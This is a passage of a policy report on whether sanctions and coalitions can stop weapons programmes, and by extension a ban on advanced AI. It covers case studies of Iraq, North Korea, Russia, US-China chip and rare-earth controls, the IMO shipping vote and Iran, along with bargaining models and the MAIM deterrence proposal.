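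On this evidence, Iraq might be the clearest success of a near-total cutoff against a weapons programme, but the war and the weapons inspections could also explain the result. The war destroyed many weapons plants, although inspectors later found nuclear sites that the bombers had not known about. The inspectors destroyed much of what the bombing had missed, including Iraq's main biological weapons plant in 1996.

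Iraq would probably never have admitted inspectors if it had not lost a war and wanted the embargo lifted. The inspectors in turn gave the embargo a specific aim, because they could identify what remained to be destroyed. Jacob (2023), in a dissertation on nuclear programmes in Iraq, Taiwan, Libya and Iran, argues that sanctions can work by limiting a programme's resources or by changing a government's reasons for having it. In Iraq, the embargo limited resources by cutting off most of the money and imports needed for rebuilding. It seems to have changed the government's reasons only in part, since Saddam still wanted the weapons.

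The embargo was also weakening. An independent inquiry led by Paul Volcker, a former chairman of the US Federal Reserve, estimated that Saddam's government made about $11 billion from smuggling oil. Jordan, Turkey and Syria bought much of it, and the United States tolerated part of the trade because Jordan and Turkey were its allies. Without the invasion, the embargo might have broken down, leaving Iraq free to restart its weapons programmes.

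### How many Iraqi children died?

Millar and Tilahun (2026), in *Banning the Worst Excesses of Economic Coercion*, call the Iraq sanctions the most sweeping embargo in modern history. They say the embargo contributed to a severe economic contraction, the decay of water and sanitation systems, and widespread deprivation. Bombing in 1991 had also damaged power stations and water plants, and the embargo made them harder to repair.

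The best-known estimate of the deaths comes from a survey that UNICEF, the UN children's agency, carried out with the Iraqi government in 1999. It found that deaths of children under five in central and southern Iraq had risen from 56 per 1,000 births in the late 1980s to 131 in the late 1990s. UNICEF calculated that if child mortality had kept falling as it did in the 1980s, about half a million fewer children would have died between 1991 and 1998.

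Surveys carried out after Saddam's fall found no such rise. Tim Dyson and Valeria Cetorelli, demographers at the London School of Economics, concluded in 2017 that his government had manipulated the 1999 figures to discredit the sanctions. The half-million estimate is therefore very probably wrong. It also included deaths from every cause, so it would not have been a count of deaths from sanctions even if the survey had been sound. The embargo may still have done harm, since child mortality had been falling quickly before 1990 and that progress largely stopped.

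The disputed figure had political effects. When an American interviewer asked in 1996 about half a million dead children, Madeleine Albright, the US ambassador to the UN, answered that "the price is worth it", a remark she later regretted. Public anger about the suffering of Iraqi children helped to erode support for the embargo. A government that lets its people suffer, or exaggerates how much they do, can therefore weaken the coalition against it.

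### North Korea since 2006

North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested its first nuclear device on 9 October 2006. Five days later the Security Council demanded that it give up its nuclear weapons, and banned sales to it of heavy arms, luxury goods and anything useful for its weapons programmes. China and Russia voted for the resolution only after the United States agreed to leave ordinary trade alone.

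The Council added sanctions after later tests, but only in small steps until 2016. In 2017 it banned North Korea's exports of coal, iron, seafood and textiles, ordered other countries to send North Korean workers home within two years, and limited the country's imports of refined oil to 500,000 barrels a year. By the time the sanctions came close to a total cutoff, North Korea had carried out six nuclear tests and launched missiles that could probably reach the United States, and the programme the sanctions were meant to prevent was nearly complete.

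The 2017 sanctions did hurt North Korea's economy. China, which accounts for more than 90% of the country's official trade, cut its recorded imports from North Korea by almost 90% in 2018. South Korea's central bank estimated that the North's economy shrank by about 4% that year. At a summit in Hanoi in February 2019, the North Korean leader, Kim Jong Un, offered to close his main nuclear complex if the United States agreed to lift most of the recent sanctions. Trump refused because Kim would have kept his weapons and other nuclear sites. The offer suggests that severe sanctions could limit the programme, though perhaps not end it.

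North Korea also found ways around the sanctions. Its tankers took on oil from other ships at sea, and it sent workers abroad under false identities. A UN panel of experts monitoring the sanctions reported in 2024 that it was investigating 58 suspected North Korean cyberattacks between 2017 and 2023, worth about $3 billion. In February 2025 the FBI blamed North Korea for stealing about $1.5 billion from Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange. A trade embargo does little to stop such income.

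China never cut off the crude oil it sends North Korea by pipeline, largely because it fears the state would collapse. Russia did more to weaken the sanctions after it invaded Ukraine and needed ammunition. North Korea supplied it with shells, missiles and eventually troops, and in March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the UN expert panel that monitored the sanctions. The panel closed at the end of April. Eleven countries, including the United States, Japan and South Korea, set up their own monitoring team that October, but it has no UN mandate. South Korea's central bank estimated that North Korea's economy grew by 3.7% in 2024, the fastest rate in eight years.

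The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated in 2025 that North Korea had about 50 warheads and enough material for up to 40 more. The sanctions have no expiry date, so they remain binding in 2026, but the Council can no longer agree to strengthen or even monitor them. Kim said in September 2025 that he would talk to the United States only if it stopped demanding that he disarm.

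The sanctions on North Korea have also harmed civilians, though it is hard to say how much. Korea Peace Now, a campaign group, estimated that sanctions-related delays and funding shortfalls in aid caused almost 4,000 deaths in 2018, mostly of young children. That estimate assumes the missing aid would have reached the people who needed it. The country had a far deadlier famine in the 1990s, before any UN sanctions, and its own border closure during the Covid-19 pandemic cut trade more sharply than the sanctions had.

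### Can a cutoff spare civilians?

The harm in Iraq led governments to favour sanctions on named leaders, companies and goods. But a narrow list can still damage a whole economy if it includes the central bank or the main exporter. Millar and Tilahun also point out that exemptions for food and medicine often fail. Licences are slow to arrive, and banks and shipping companies may refuse even legal business for fear of penalties. Millar and Tilahun propose a treaty that would require stronger exemptions and independent assessments of the harm to civilians.

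Exemptions also give the target's government a source of money and control. From late 1996, the Oil-for-Food Programme let Iraq sell oil to pay for food, medicine and other civilian goods. Volcker's inquiry found that Saddam's government took about $1.8 billion in kickbacks and surcharges from the companies involved. The government also ran the ration system in most of the country, so Iraqis there depended on it for food.

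Pape argues that rulers can protect themselves and their supporters from sanctions by shifting the burden onto opponents and people with no political influence. Nationalism can make the rest of the population more willing to endure the hardship. If he is right, increasing civilian hardship may put little extra pressure on the people who decide whether to build a weapon. A coalition would then do better to concentrate on cutting off the money, machines and materials the programme needs.

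### What the successes had in common

South Korea and Taiwan gave up their programmes before they had a bomb, under pressure from an ally they could not replace. Iraq lost its programmes after a military defeat, also before it had a nuclear weapon. North Korea faced its heaviest sanctions only after it could already deter an attack. A government at that stage has to give up a weapon it relies on, rather than just a plan for one. The Security Council acted within five days of North Korea's first test, but the speed of that response mattered less than how long it took to agree on severe sanctions.

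A second difference is whether the target had other trading partners. *Hit It with Your Best Shot* (Kilcrease 2026), a review of 20 cases of American economic pressure for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, concludes that any country with a large share of the relevant trade can undermine the pressure, so a coalition needs its adversaries' cooperation as much as its allies'. American oil companies undermined the sanctions on Italy by supplying it, although the United States was not an adversary of the coalition. Iraq had no such supplier in 1990, while North Korea had China throughout and Russia as well from 2023.

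Kilcrease also expects every target to adapt. Adding sanctions one at a time, as the Security Council did with North Korea, gives the target years to build smuggling routes before the serious ones take effect. The argument for moving gradually is that it leaves the coalition with further sanctions to threaten and may be all that members such as China will accept.

The target also has to believe the sanctions will end if it complies. Suppose sanctions do a government 10 units of harm, and it expects 7 of those to continue even if it gives up its programme. Compliance then spares it only 3. CNAS (2019) warned that Washington had repeatedly punished adversaries that limited their nuclear programmes, and that this would make sanctions less effective. In March 1997 Albright, by then secretary of state, said the United States did not agree that sanctions should end if Iraq met its weapons obligations.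 That gave Saddam less reason to cooperate with inspectors.

Libya gave up its nuclear and chemical programmes in December 2003, after years of sanctions, and the United States lifted most of its own sanctions within a year. But in 2011 NATO air strikes helped rebels overthrow Libya's leader, Muammar Gaddafi. North Korea's foreign ministry said at the time that Libya's disarmament had been a trick to make the country easier to invade. A promise to lift sanctions may therefore not be enough to persuade a government that wants the weapon in order to survive. South Korea and Taiwan could rely on American protection after they gave up their programmes, but a coalition may find it very hard to offer an enemy similar protection.

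## Can a coalition punish a great power?

South Korea and Taiwan had no way to retaliate when the United States pressed them to give up their nuclear programmes. A ban on advanced AI would have to restrain the United States and China, which lead in the technology and together account for more than two-fifths of the world economy. Losing trade with these two would hurt other countries most, and either could retaliate severely against any country that tried to punish it.

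No coalition has tried to cut off either country completely, so the evidence comes from smaller disputes. In one, over shipping emissions, the great power threatened to sanction the countries that were cooperating.

### Russia since 2014

Russia should be the easiest great power to sanction. It has a large nuclear arsenal, but its economy made up only about 2% of world output before it invaded Ukraine in 2022. However, it had been preparing for sanctions for eight years. After it annexed Crimea in 2014, the United States and the European Union restricted its access to finance, and Visa and Mastercard stopped serving some Russian banks. Russia responded by building its own card network, Mir, and its own messaging system for banks. Its central bank raised its reserves from about $360 billion in early 2015 to about $630 billion in February 2022, and cut the dollar's share from more than 40%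 to about 11%.

Some of Russia's preparations for sanctions worked. When Visa and Mastercard left in March 2022, Russians could still pay with their cards at home. But moving much of its reserves out of dollars and into euros and other Western currencies was a costly mistake. The move would have helped if only the United States had imposed sanctions, but Europe and Japan joined in, and the coalition froze about $300 billion, nearly half of Russia's reserves.

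In April 2022 the International Monetary Fund expected Russia's economy to shrink by 8.5% that year. It shrank by less than 2%, grew by about 4% in each of the next two years, and slowed to about 1% growth in 2025. These figures understate the harm because they count military production, including shells fired in Ukraine, as output. Russian car production fell by about two-thirds in 2022, and by October 2024 the central bank had raised its interest rate to 21% to contain inflation.

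Sanctions did not stop Russia from making weapons. NATO officials estimated in early 2024 that it was producing about 3 million artillery shells a year, compared with 1.2 million for the United States and Europe together. The Kyiv School of Economics found that Russia's imports of the goods its forces needed most, such as microchips, were only 10% lower in the first ten months of 2023 than before the sanctions. Traders in China, Hong Kong, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates had taken over much of the supply. But researchers at the Bank of Finland estimated that Chinese exporters raised the prices they charged Russia for restricted goods by 87% between 2021 and 2024, compared with 9% for other customers. Russia might have built more weapons without sanctions, but nobody knows how many more.

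Russia also retaliated by cutting off most of its pipeline gas to Europe in 2022. EU governments set aside about €540 billion between September 2021 and January 2023 to protect households and companies from high energy prices, although prices had begun to rise before the war. The EU reduced Russia's share of its gas imports from 45% in 2021 to 19% in 2024. A rich coalition can therefore do without most of what a major supplier sold it, but the EU needed years to do so and kept paying Russia in the meantime.

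The countries that helped Russia most were the hardest to punish. In August 2025 President Trump put an extra 25% tariff on Indian goods because India was buying Russian oil. He imposed no such tariff on China, which bought more. His secretary of state, Marco Rubio, explained that penalising Chinese refiners would raise oil prices for everyone.

### Chips against rare earths

The United States and China have each tried to withhold something the other needs. Since 2022 the United States has restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China. China controls rare earths, a group of metals used in the strong magnets inside cars, missiles and many other machines. It refines about 90% of the world's supply, according to the International Energy Agency.

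In April 2025, as Trump raised tariffs on Chinese goods to 145%, China began requiring licences to export seven rare earths. The next month Ford closed a factory in Chicago for a week because it had run short of magnets. China widened the controls that October, and Trump threatened another 100% tariff. At the end of the month he and Xi Jinping agreed to a truce in Busan, South Korea. China suspended its October controls for a year. The United States lowered its tariffs and suspended a new rule extending its export restrictions to the subsidiaries of blacklisted Chinese companies.

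American officials had long insisted that export controls imposed for security reasons were not negotiable. According to The Business Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026), China's control of critical minerals helped make Washington back down.

Timing probably mattered more than the total damage. A carmaker without magnets stops work within weeks, while an AI company without new chips falls behind over months or years. Suppose that after a complete break, the United States runs out of magnets in two months and then loses 3 points a month, while China loses 4 points a month starting at the end of the first year. After twelve months the United States has lost 30 points and China none. China's total losses do not catch up until the 42nd month, and a government that faces elections may well settle before then.

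Trump agreed in December 2025 to let Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, sell China its powerful H200 in return for 25% of the revenue. Fear of losing rare earths may have contributed, but Nvidia had also lobbied hard for the sales, arguing that they would keep China dependent on American technology.

The United States has not given up its chip controls, however. In September 2026 the United States and China extended their trade truce by two months, to 10 January 2027 (ChinaTechNews, *US, China extend trade truce to Jan 10*, 2026). On 16 November, just before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department issued a rule aimed at Chinese companies that rent advanced chips in other countries. Exporters now need a licence to supply any data centre, anywhere, that gives such companies access to more than a set amount of computing power (The National Law Review, *BIS Targets Remote Access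 to Advanced Computing*, 2026). TechCrunch calculated that this amount equals about 750 Nvidia H100 or H200 chips (cited in The Vanguard USA, *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad*, 2026).

China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if the United States persisted with its restrictions, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). But a week later it extended its suspension of a ban on selling the United States gallium, germanium and antimony, which chipmakers and weapons manufacturers use. The suspension now lasts only until 27 January. VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) reports that China still requires export licences and forbids sales to the American military. The day after the extension, Washington announced plans for a 20% tariff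 on Chinese goods.

Mutual dependence seems to have deterred the United States and China from a complete break, but not from smaller attacks. It also gave China the stronger position in 2025, because the United States needed magnets sooner than China needed chips. But neither government thought its survival was at stake. An American president who believed China was about to gain a decisive advantage might accept months of closed car factories, and Xi might accept at least as much disruption.

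Neither side can escape its dependence quickly. The US government bought a stake in the mining company MP Materials in July 2025 and agreed to support a large new magnet factory due to open in 2028. Mint's *While US-China agreement offers trade relief* (2026) describes research on the tariffs of 2018 and 2019, which found that affected American firms took three years on average to find a new Asian supplier outside China. Ordinary goods can be easier to replace. American imports from China fell by about $130 billion in 2025, and imports from other countries replaced roughly two-thirds of that.

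### Have the controls held back China's chip industry?

Chip controls have probably slowed China's production of advanced AI chips while strengthening its determination to make them. China wanted its own chip industry long before the controls, and it set up a national chip fund in 2014 and published self-sufficiency targets in 2015. But Chinese companies usually preferred better foreign chips and tools when they could get them, and the controls gave them a reason to buy from domestic suppliers.

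The most important restriction is on extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest circuits on chips and are made commercially only by the Dutch company ASML. The Netherlands, under American pressure, has kept them out of China since 2019. Huawei surprised American officials in 2023 with a phone processor that a Chinese factory had made with older machines, but that method is slower and wastes more chips. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, who runs American export controls, told Congress that Huawei would make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year, when Nvidia was selling millions. Kessler had an interest in showing that the controls worked, but Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, had also said in 2024 that his problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money.

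The November 2026 rule is further evidence that China has not caught up. Chinese companies were training models on American chips in countries such as Malaysia and Thailand, according to bdnews24's *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026). They would have had much less reason to do so if they could have bought enough good chips at home.

China put another 344 billion yuan, about $47 billion, into its chip fund in 2024. In August 2025, its officials urged companies to avoid the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with US export controls. That December, Reuters reported that a laboratory in Shenzhen had built a prototype EUV machine, which had not yet produced a working chip. The government was aiming for working chips by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

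If these dates are about right, the restrictions will have delayed China by roughly a decade on EUV and perhaps less on AI chips. By withholding this technology now to stay ahead of China, the United States is using up a threat that it might later need to enforce a ban.

### The shipping vote

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency that regulates shipping, came close to adopting the first global charge on an industry's greenhouse gas emissions. Under its Net-Zero Framework, ships that missed their targets would pay $100 for each tonne of excess emissions, or $380 if they missed by more. The money would help poorer countries and reward cleaner ships. Enforcement looked strong because a ship that breaks the IMO's pollution rules can lose the certificate it needs for insurance and bank loans, even if it trades with a country that never ratified those rules. In April 2025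 governments approved the plan by 63 votes to 16, with 24 abstentions, according to Dialogue Earth's *How countries failed to steer shipping to net zero*.

The United States then tried to stop the plan's final adoption. Before the October meeting it threatened the plan's supporters with visa restrictions on their sailors, extra fees for their ships in American ports and sanctions on their officials. Delegates from a Pacific island state told Dialogue Earth that senior American officials had pressed several Pacific governments to withdraw their support. On 17 October, governments voted by 57 to 49 to postpone the decision for a year, with 21 abstentions. If four of the 57 had voted against postponement, the motion would have failed, though the plan would still have needed a two-thirds majority to be adopted.

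The threats were not the only reason for the result. China, India and Kenya supported the plan in April but later voted to delay it. Fear of visa restrictions is unlikely to explain China's vote, since China was confronting the United States over rare earths that month. Some Caribbean and Pacific delegates worried that higher shipping costs would make imported food more expensive. Analysts at University College London, quoted in India Shipping News' *Post-mortem on IMO's Net Zero Framework discussions*, considered American and Saudi pressure central but found it hard to separate the causes of the change in votes.

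Support for the Net-Zero Framework partly recovered in 2026. In May, between 55 and 59 states were in favour, depending on the count, according to The Maritime Executive's *IMO Delays Decisions but Maps Steps for Net-Zero Framework* (2026). But the United States had also gained useful partners. *IMO Climate Talks Stay Alive as Carbon Plan Survives U.S. Pushback* (Schuler, 2026) reports that Washington named Saudi Arabia, Liberia, Panama and Argentina as partners. Liberia and Panama are important because they register a large part of the world's fleet, and states with more than half of registered tonnage can overturn an IMO vote by objecting in writing.

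When the IMO met again on 30 November, it gave the day reserved for the adoption vote to the regular committee, so the vote never took place. On 4 December it postponed the decision to 2027. Negotiators will work from a weaker text, according to Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026). That text reopens the emissions targets and would let companies invest in cleaner shipping for a profit instead of paying into the fund. The rules could now take effect in 2029 at the earliest, two years later than planned. The World Resources Institute's *Another Delay at IMO Leaves Shipping Industry Without the Certainty It Needs* (2026) blames "a handful of countries", but in May Schuler had described the opposing blocs as similar in size.

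The United States obtained the first delay without carrying out its threats. Its task was easier than that of a coalition punishing a violator, because it only had to frighten or persuade enough governments to block a vote. In the earlier example of a treaty backed by trade restrictions, each member's market was worth 0.25 points to a state that joined, and the tipping point was six members. If an outside power threatens to take 1 point from every state that joins, the tipping point rises to ten. If it threatens to take more than 3.25 points, a state will stay out even when all 19 others have joined.

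### How a coalition could win

A coalition would have its best chance if it withheld a few things that the violator could not replace, instead of cutting off all trade. Making advanced AI chips requires ASML's machines, factories like those of Taiwan's TSMC, and high-speed memory that comes mostly from two South Korean companies and one American one. A handful of governments could stop these supplies, so fewer countries would have a chance to free-ride than in a worldwide embargo. They would lose those sales but could keep buying the violator's other goods. The EUV ban has already lasted seven years, far longer than the oil or grain embargoes usually held.

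The United States needs these suppliers as well, and some proposals for a coalition of middle powers depend on this. But Washington also has considerable leverage over the suppliers, because ASML's machines contain American parts and Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands all rely on the United States for their defence.

The coalition would also have to act together from the start. Russia, for example, had protected itself against action by one country, but it lost access to reserves that several countries froze together.

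Members would have to share their losses too. Suppose 20 states each gain 1 point from enforcing a rule, and a great power threatens to take 10 points from whichever state leads the enforcement. A state bearing that loss alone would back down. If all 20 share it, each loses half a point and is still better off. Sharing would not help if the great power took 10 points from every member, but to do that it would have to give up trade with all of them.

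Governments find it hard to promise to cover one another's losses, even when they agree on the aim. Most of Russia's frozen reserves sit in Belgium, at the financial company Euroclear. When the EU considered using them to fund a loan to Ukraine in 2025, Belgium feared Russian lawsuits and retaliation. It asked the other members to guarantee it against any loss, but they could not agree on terms. That December the EU decided to borrow €90 billion for Ukraine instead and left the reserves frozen. Belgium was asking a rich and fairly united bloc for protection against Russia, so a mixed group of countries would probably find it even harder to insure one another against China or the United States.

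### What a great power could still do

Retaliation against a small country can hurt its partners before they have agreed to help it. In September 2025 the Dutch government took control of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned maker of simple chips, because it feared that the owner would move production and technology out of Europe. China blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese factory, which packaged most of the company's chips. Carmakers in several countries ran short within weeks, and Honda had to stop production in Mexico. Nexperia's chips are cheap and other companies make similar ones, but carmakers could not test and approve replacements fast enough. The Dutch government suspended its order in November.

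The other great power may also refuse to take part. Russia withstood sanctions largely because China kept trading with it. In a race for superintelligence, the United States and China would each have a strong motive to join sanctions on the other. But a country sanctioned by its main rival would find it hard to believe that complying would end the sanctions. Smaller states might doubt it too, and decline to help one power win.

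A more basic problem is that withholding chips does not remove the ones a country already has. Suppose a government controls a million advanced chips, and a forbidden training run would take 100,000 of them for four months. A perfect embargo would stop its stock from growing, but it would still have ten times as many chips as it needed. Those chips would keep working for several years, and the run would require fewer of them if algorithms improved in that time.

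Cutting off supplies would therefore work best against a state that still had to build or buy most of its computing power. The United States passed that stage some time ago, and China may soon pass it too. A coalition could punish either of them for cheating and slow their next generation of hardware, but that alone probably would not stop a government that had enough chips and believed it was months from a decisive advantage.

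## What happens when sanctions fail to stop a violator?

If sanctions do not stop a state from building a forbidden weapon, its rivals must either accept the weapon or try to destroy the programme by force. Both sides might prefer a settlement in which the violator gets its weapon and promises not to exploit it, but, as in Fearon's 1995 model, nothing would make the violator keep that promise once the weapon had made it stronger.

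Powell's *Commitment Problems and Shifting Power as a Cause of Conflict* shows when a commitment problem leads to war. In the model, two states divide benefits that arrive each period. They can agree on how to divide the current benefits but cannot commit to any later division. The rising state would willingly give its rival enough to prevent a war, but the most it can credibly offer is everything available now plus whatever the rival could still win by fighting later. If the rival is about to become much weaker, that offer may be worth less to it than fighting now.

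### How large and how fast a shift leads to war

Suppose states A and B divide benefits worth 10 points a year. With a discount factor of 0.9, all present and future benefits are worth 100 points. A war would destroy a fifth of that, and the winner would take the rest. A has a 70% chance of winning now, so a war is worth 56 points to it. If A waits, B can give it all 10 of this year's points, and A can still fight next year with whatever odds it has then.

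| A's chance of winning next year | Most A can get by waiting | A's better choice |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 60.4 | Wait |
| 65% | 56.8 | Wait |
| 60% | 53.2 | Fight now |
| 30% | 31.6 | Fight now |

A will tolerate a fall of about six percentage points in its chance of winning in a year. If that chance dropped steadily from 70% to 30% over eight years, B could keep the peace every year by making concessions, but if the same drop took four years, A would attack at once.

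A's choice also depends on how destructive war would be. If war destroyed half of everything, A would tolerate a fall of about 14 points in a year. If it destroyed nine-tenths, as a nuclear war might, fighting would be worth only 7 points to A, less than this year's benefits alone, so A would never choose it.

Powell concedes that the theory seems to require an implausibly large shift in power, because a state that is falling behind can usually spend more on arms. A first nuclear weapon is one of the few things that could change the balance of power so quickly, and a superintelligence might be another. He also notes that outside help, such as loans or foreign aid, can prevent a war by increasing what the rising state can offer immediately.

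### Attacking a programme that does not exist

Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro pointed out in *Known Unknowns* (2014) that most sudden shifts in power happen because a state decides to arm. If its rival can see that decision and would respond with an attack, the threat deters the state from starting. The danger comes from programmes the rival cannot see, because a state that might finish in secret is tempted to try, and a rival that knows this may attack on thin evidence.

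In the example above, suppose B might have a secret programme that would cut A's chance of winning to 30% next year. Waiting is worth 31.6 points to A if the programme exists and 60.4 if it does not, while attacking is worth 56. A therefore prefers to attack if it thinks the programme is more than about 15% likely. If A attacked whenever the likelihood was 20%, B would turn out to have no programme four times in five. If war destroyed half of everything instead of a fifth, the threshold for attacking would be 36%.

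A state that can attack effectively and with little loss to itself is therefore more likely to attack an innocent state by mistake. Debs and Monteiro reach the same conclusion in their model and use it to explain why the United States invaded Iraq in 2003 with so little proof of a weapons programme. Inspections could protect an innocent state from such an attack if the attacker does not use them to choose targets.

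### The 2015 deal with Iran

Governments have tried sanctions, a negotiated limit and bombing on Iran's nuclear programme, in roughly that order. In 2006 the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites, reported Iran to the UN Security Council for failing to cooperate with an investigation into undeclared work. According to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026), the Council told Iran to halt certain activities and imposed a series of sanctions when it did not. Iran kept adding centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. By 2013 American officials thought Iran was two or three months from having enough weapons-grade uranium for a bomb.

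In July 2015 Iran made a deal with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia, China and the European Union. It agreed to enrich uranium with only about 5,000 of its roughly 19,000 centrifuges for ten years. For 15 years it would enrich uranium to no more than 3.67% (a bomb needs about 90%) and keep no more than 300 kg of it. American officials estimated that these limits lengthened the breakout time to about a year, which they thought was long enough for others to notice a violation and respond. In return the UN, the EU and the United States lifted many of their sanctions, and Iran's oil exports roughly doubled.

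Sanctions helped produce the nuclear deal with Iran, especially after the EU stopped buying Iranian oil in 2012. But the United States also gave up its demand that Iran stop enriching uranium altogether, so the case does not show that economic pressure alone would have been enough.

The Iran deal's "snapback" clause addressed the veto problem that had worried Bernard Baruch in 1946. If any participant complained of a serious violation, the old UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. The United States, Britain or France could veto that vote, so Russia and China could not stop the sanctions from returning. The clause was due to expire in October 2025.

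### A punisher that leaves

The 2015 Iran nuclear deal had no penalty for a participant that withdrew. In March 2015, before negotiators had finished, 47 Republican senators warned Iran's leaders that the next president could revoke it "with the stroke of a pen". President Trump withdrew the United States in May 2018, although inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the main limits. He objected that those limits would expire and that the deal did not cover Iran's missiles or its support for armed groups abroad.

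The other participants wanted to keep trading with Iran, but American sanctions also threatened foreign companies that did business there. The French oil company Total abandoned a large gas project within months, despite an EU law forbidding European firms to comply with the sanctions. One powerful participant therefore cancelled most of the reward that all of them had promised.

Iran kept to the limits for another year and then broke them in steps. In April 2021 it announced that it would enrich uranium to 60%, two days after an explosion at its Natanz enrichment plant that it blamed on Israel. In July 2024 the American secretary of state, Antony Blinken, put its breakout time at one or two weeks. Trump's objection to the expiry dates was reasonable, but leaving the deal brought Iran to the nuclear threshold years before the deal's main limits on enrichment would have ended.

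The United States also lost the ability to use snapback. When it tried to trigger the clause in August 2020, 13 of the Council's 15 members objected that it was no longer a participant, and most governments ignored its announcement that the sanctions had returned.

### The strikes of June 2025

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its inspection obligations, according to The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UNSC*. The same day, Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors were due to visit it on 13 June, as Libnanews' *Iran* (2026) reports, but Israel began bombing Iran that day. American and Iranian negotiators had planned to meet on 15 June. On 22 June the United States joined the bombing, striking three nuclear sites.

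The attack fits Debs and Monteiro's theory fairly well. In March the American director of national intelligence had told Congress that Iran was not building a nuclear weapon, while Israel said Iran was getting close to one. Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, enough for up to ten bombs if enriched further. A government that feared an Iranian bomb had little time to find out whether Iran meant to take that step.

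The bombing damaged the programme, and the Pentagon estimated the setback at one to two years. The IAEA's head, Rafael Grossi, told the Security Council in October 2026 that his agency had seen no attempt to repair or rebuild the damaged sites, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire : Téhéran refuse l'accès à ses sites touchés à l'AIEA* (2026).

But the attack also ended the monitoring of Iran's most sensitive material. Inspectors visited Iranian facilities almost daily before the attack but have not entered the bombed sites since, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. They no longer know where the 60% uranium is, or what happened to another 8,600 kg enriched to lower levels. The strikes probably lengthened the time Iran would need at its known plants but made it much harder to tell whether it was using a secret one.

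### Snapback without Russia and China

On 28 August 2025, Britain, France and Germany triggered snapback, the process for restoring UN sanctions on Iran, seven weeks before it expired. They offered to delay the sanctions if Iran readmitted inspectors, accounted for its uranium and resumed talks with the United States. On 19 September, only four of the Security Council's 15 members voted to keep the sanctions lifted, and the sanctions returned at the end of the month.

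The clause worked as its drafters intended, since Iran's supporters could not block the sanctions. But each government still had to enforce them itself, and Russia and China refused, calling the sanctions legally void. Iran agreed, and cancelled an inspection arrangement it had reached with the IAEA earlier that month.

The expiry date also forced the Europeans to use their one large threat or lose it. They used it two months after the bombing, when Iran had little reason to think that compliance would keep it safe.

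### The war of 2026

The United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February 2026, during another round of negotiations, and killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. The American government gave several reasons, including preventing an Iranian bomb and changing the regime. Iran fired missiles and drones at Israel and at American allies in the Gulf, and blocked the Strait of Hormuz, causing the largest disruption of oil supplies on record. As a result, countries that had no part in the decision to attack paid more for fuel.

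A ceasefire began in April, and in June the United States and Iran signed a memorandum to end the war. They set a 17 August deadline for agreeing on Iran's nuclear programme and the removal of sanctions, according to Global Times' *Iran's FM says diplomacy still possible if U.S. shows seriousness* (2026). My Big Plunge's *Iran Rejects US Claims on Nuclear Inspections* reports that Washington let Iran sell oil in dollars for 60 days as an inducement. Such a short waiver kept pressure on Iran because it was easy to withdraw, but that also made it a weak promise to a government that had already lost the benefits of a ten-year deal in less than three years. Fighting resumed in July, and the deadline passed without an agreement.

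On 9 September the IAEA's board voted 23 to 3 to report Iran to the Security Council, with Russia, China and Niger against. The Arms Control Association thinks the Council is unlikely to act, because Russia and China can veto any new measure. The snapback mechanism, which restored earlier UN sanctions on Iran, can't be used again.

In November Grossi reported that his agency could not rule out that Iran had diverted nuclear material. Libnanews points out that this is not evidence of diversion. Iran, Russia and China said full inspections could resume only after the attacks and threats had ended and Iran had credible guarantees against new ones, according to Israel National News' *Iran's enriched uranium raises alarm as Western powers demand inspections*. An Iranian deputy foreign minister suspected that the agency wanted to see the bombed sites to measure how well American weapons had worked.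 The United States had meanwhile offered $20 million for information about the programme.

Iran and its enemies now both face Powell's commitment problem. Iran cannot convince them that it will never build a bomb, and they cannot convince Iran that they will leave its uranium alone once they know where it is. Coe and Vaynman's trade-off between transparency and security is about as severe here as it can get.

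The attacks may also have made a bomb more attractive to Iran. The Insider, a Russian news site, reported that on 12 November Iran's Assembly of Experts, the clerics who choose the supreme leader, urged the government to consider leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Iran has not left, and in early December its foreign minister said it would still negotiate if the United States was serious.

### Mutual assured AI malfunction

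Some researchers expect states to make similar threats against AI projects. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, argue that a state that sees a rival about to dominate the world through AI would try to disable the rival's project. If every leading state expects this, none should try to dominate. They call the result mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. A state's methods could range from covert sabotage to cyberattacks and, as a last resort, physical attacks on data centres.

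Hendrycks and colleagues say they are describing a situation that may soon exist, and deny that they are calling for attacks. They also recommend ways to make it more stable. They think a treaty with no force behind it would not hold, but that the threat of sabotage would give states some leverage to demand inspections.

IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* breaks the argument into three claims: China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone developed superintelligence, China would therefore act to prevent that, and the United States would then back down rather than risk a world war. Each claim is plausible, but the conclusion depends on all three. If each had an 80% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all three are true would be about 51%.

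Under nuclear deterrence, a state retaliates after an unmistakable attack, but a state relying on MAIM has to attack first, based on its own judgement of how close a rival is. Debs and Monteiro expect mistakes in this situation.

### Where is the line?

Nobody can say exactly when an AI project becomes a bid for dominance, because AI improves gradually and the same data centre can serve office workers or train a dangerous model. If the line is vague, one state may cross it without meaning to, or its rival may attack too early.

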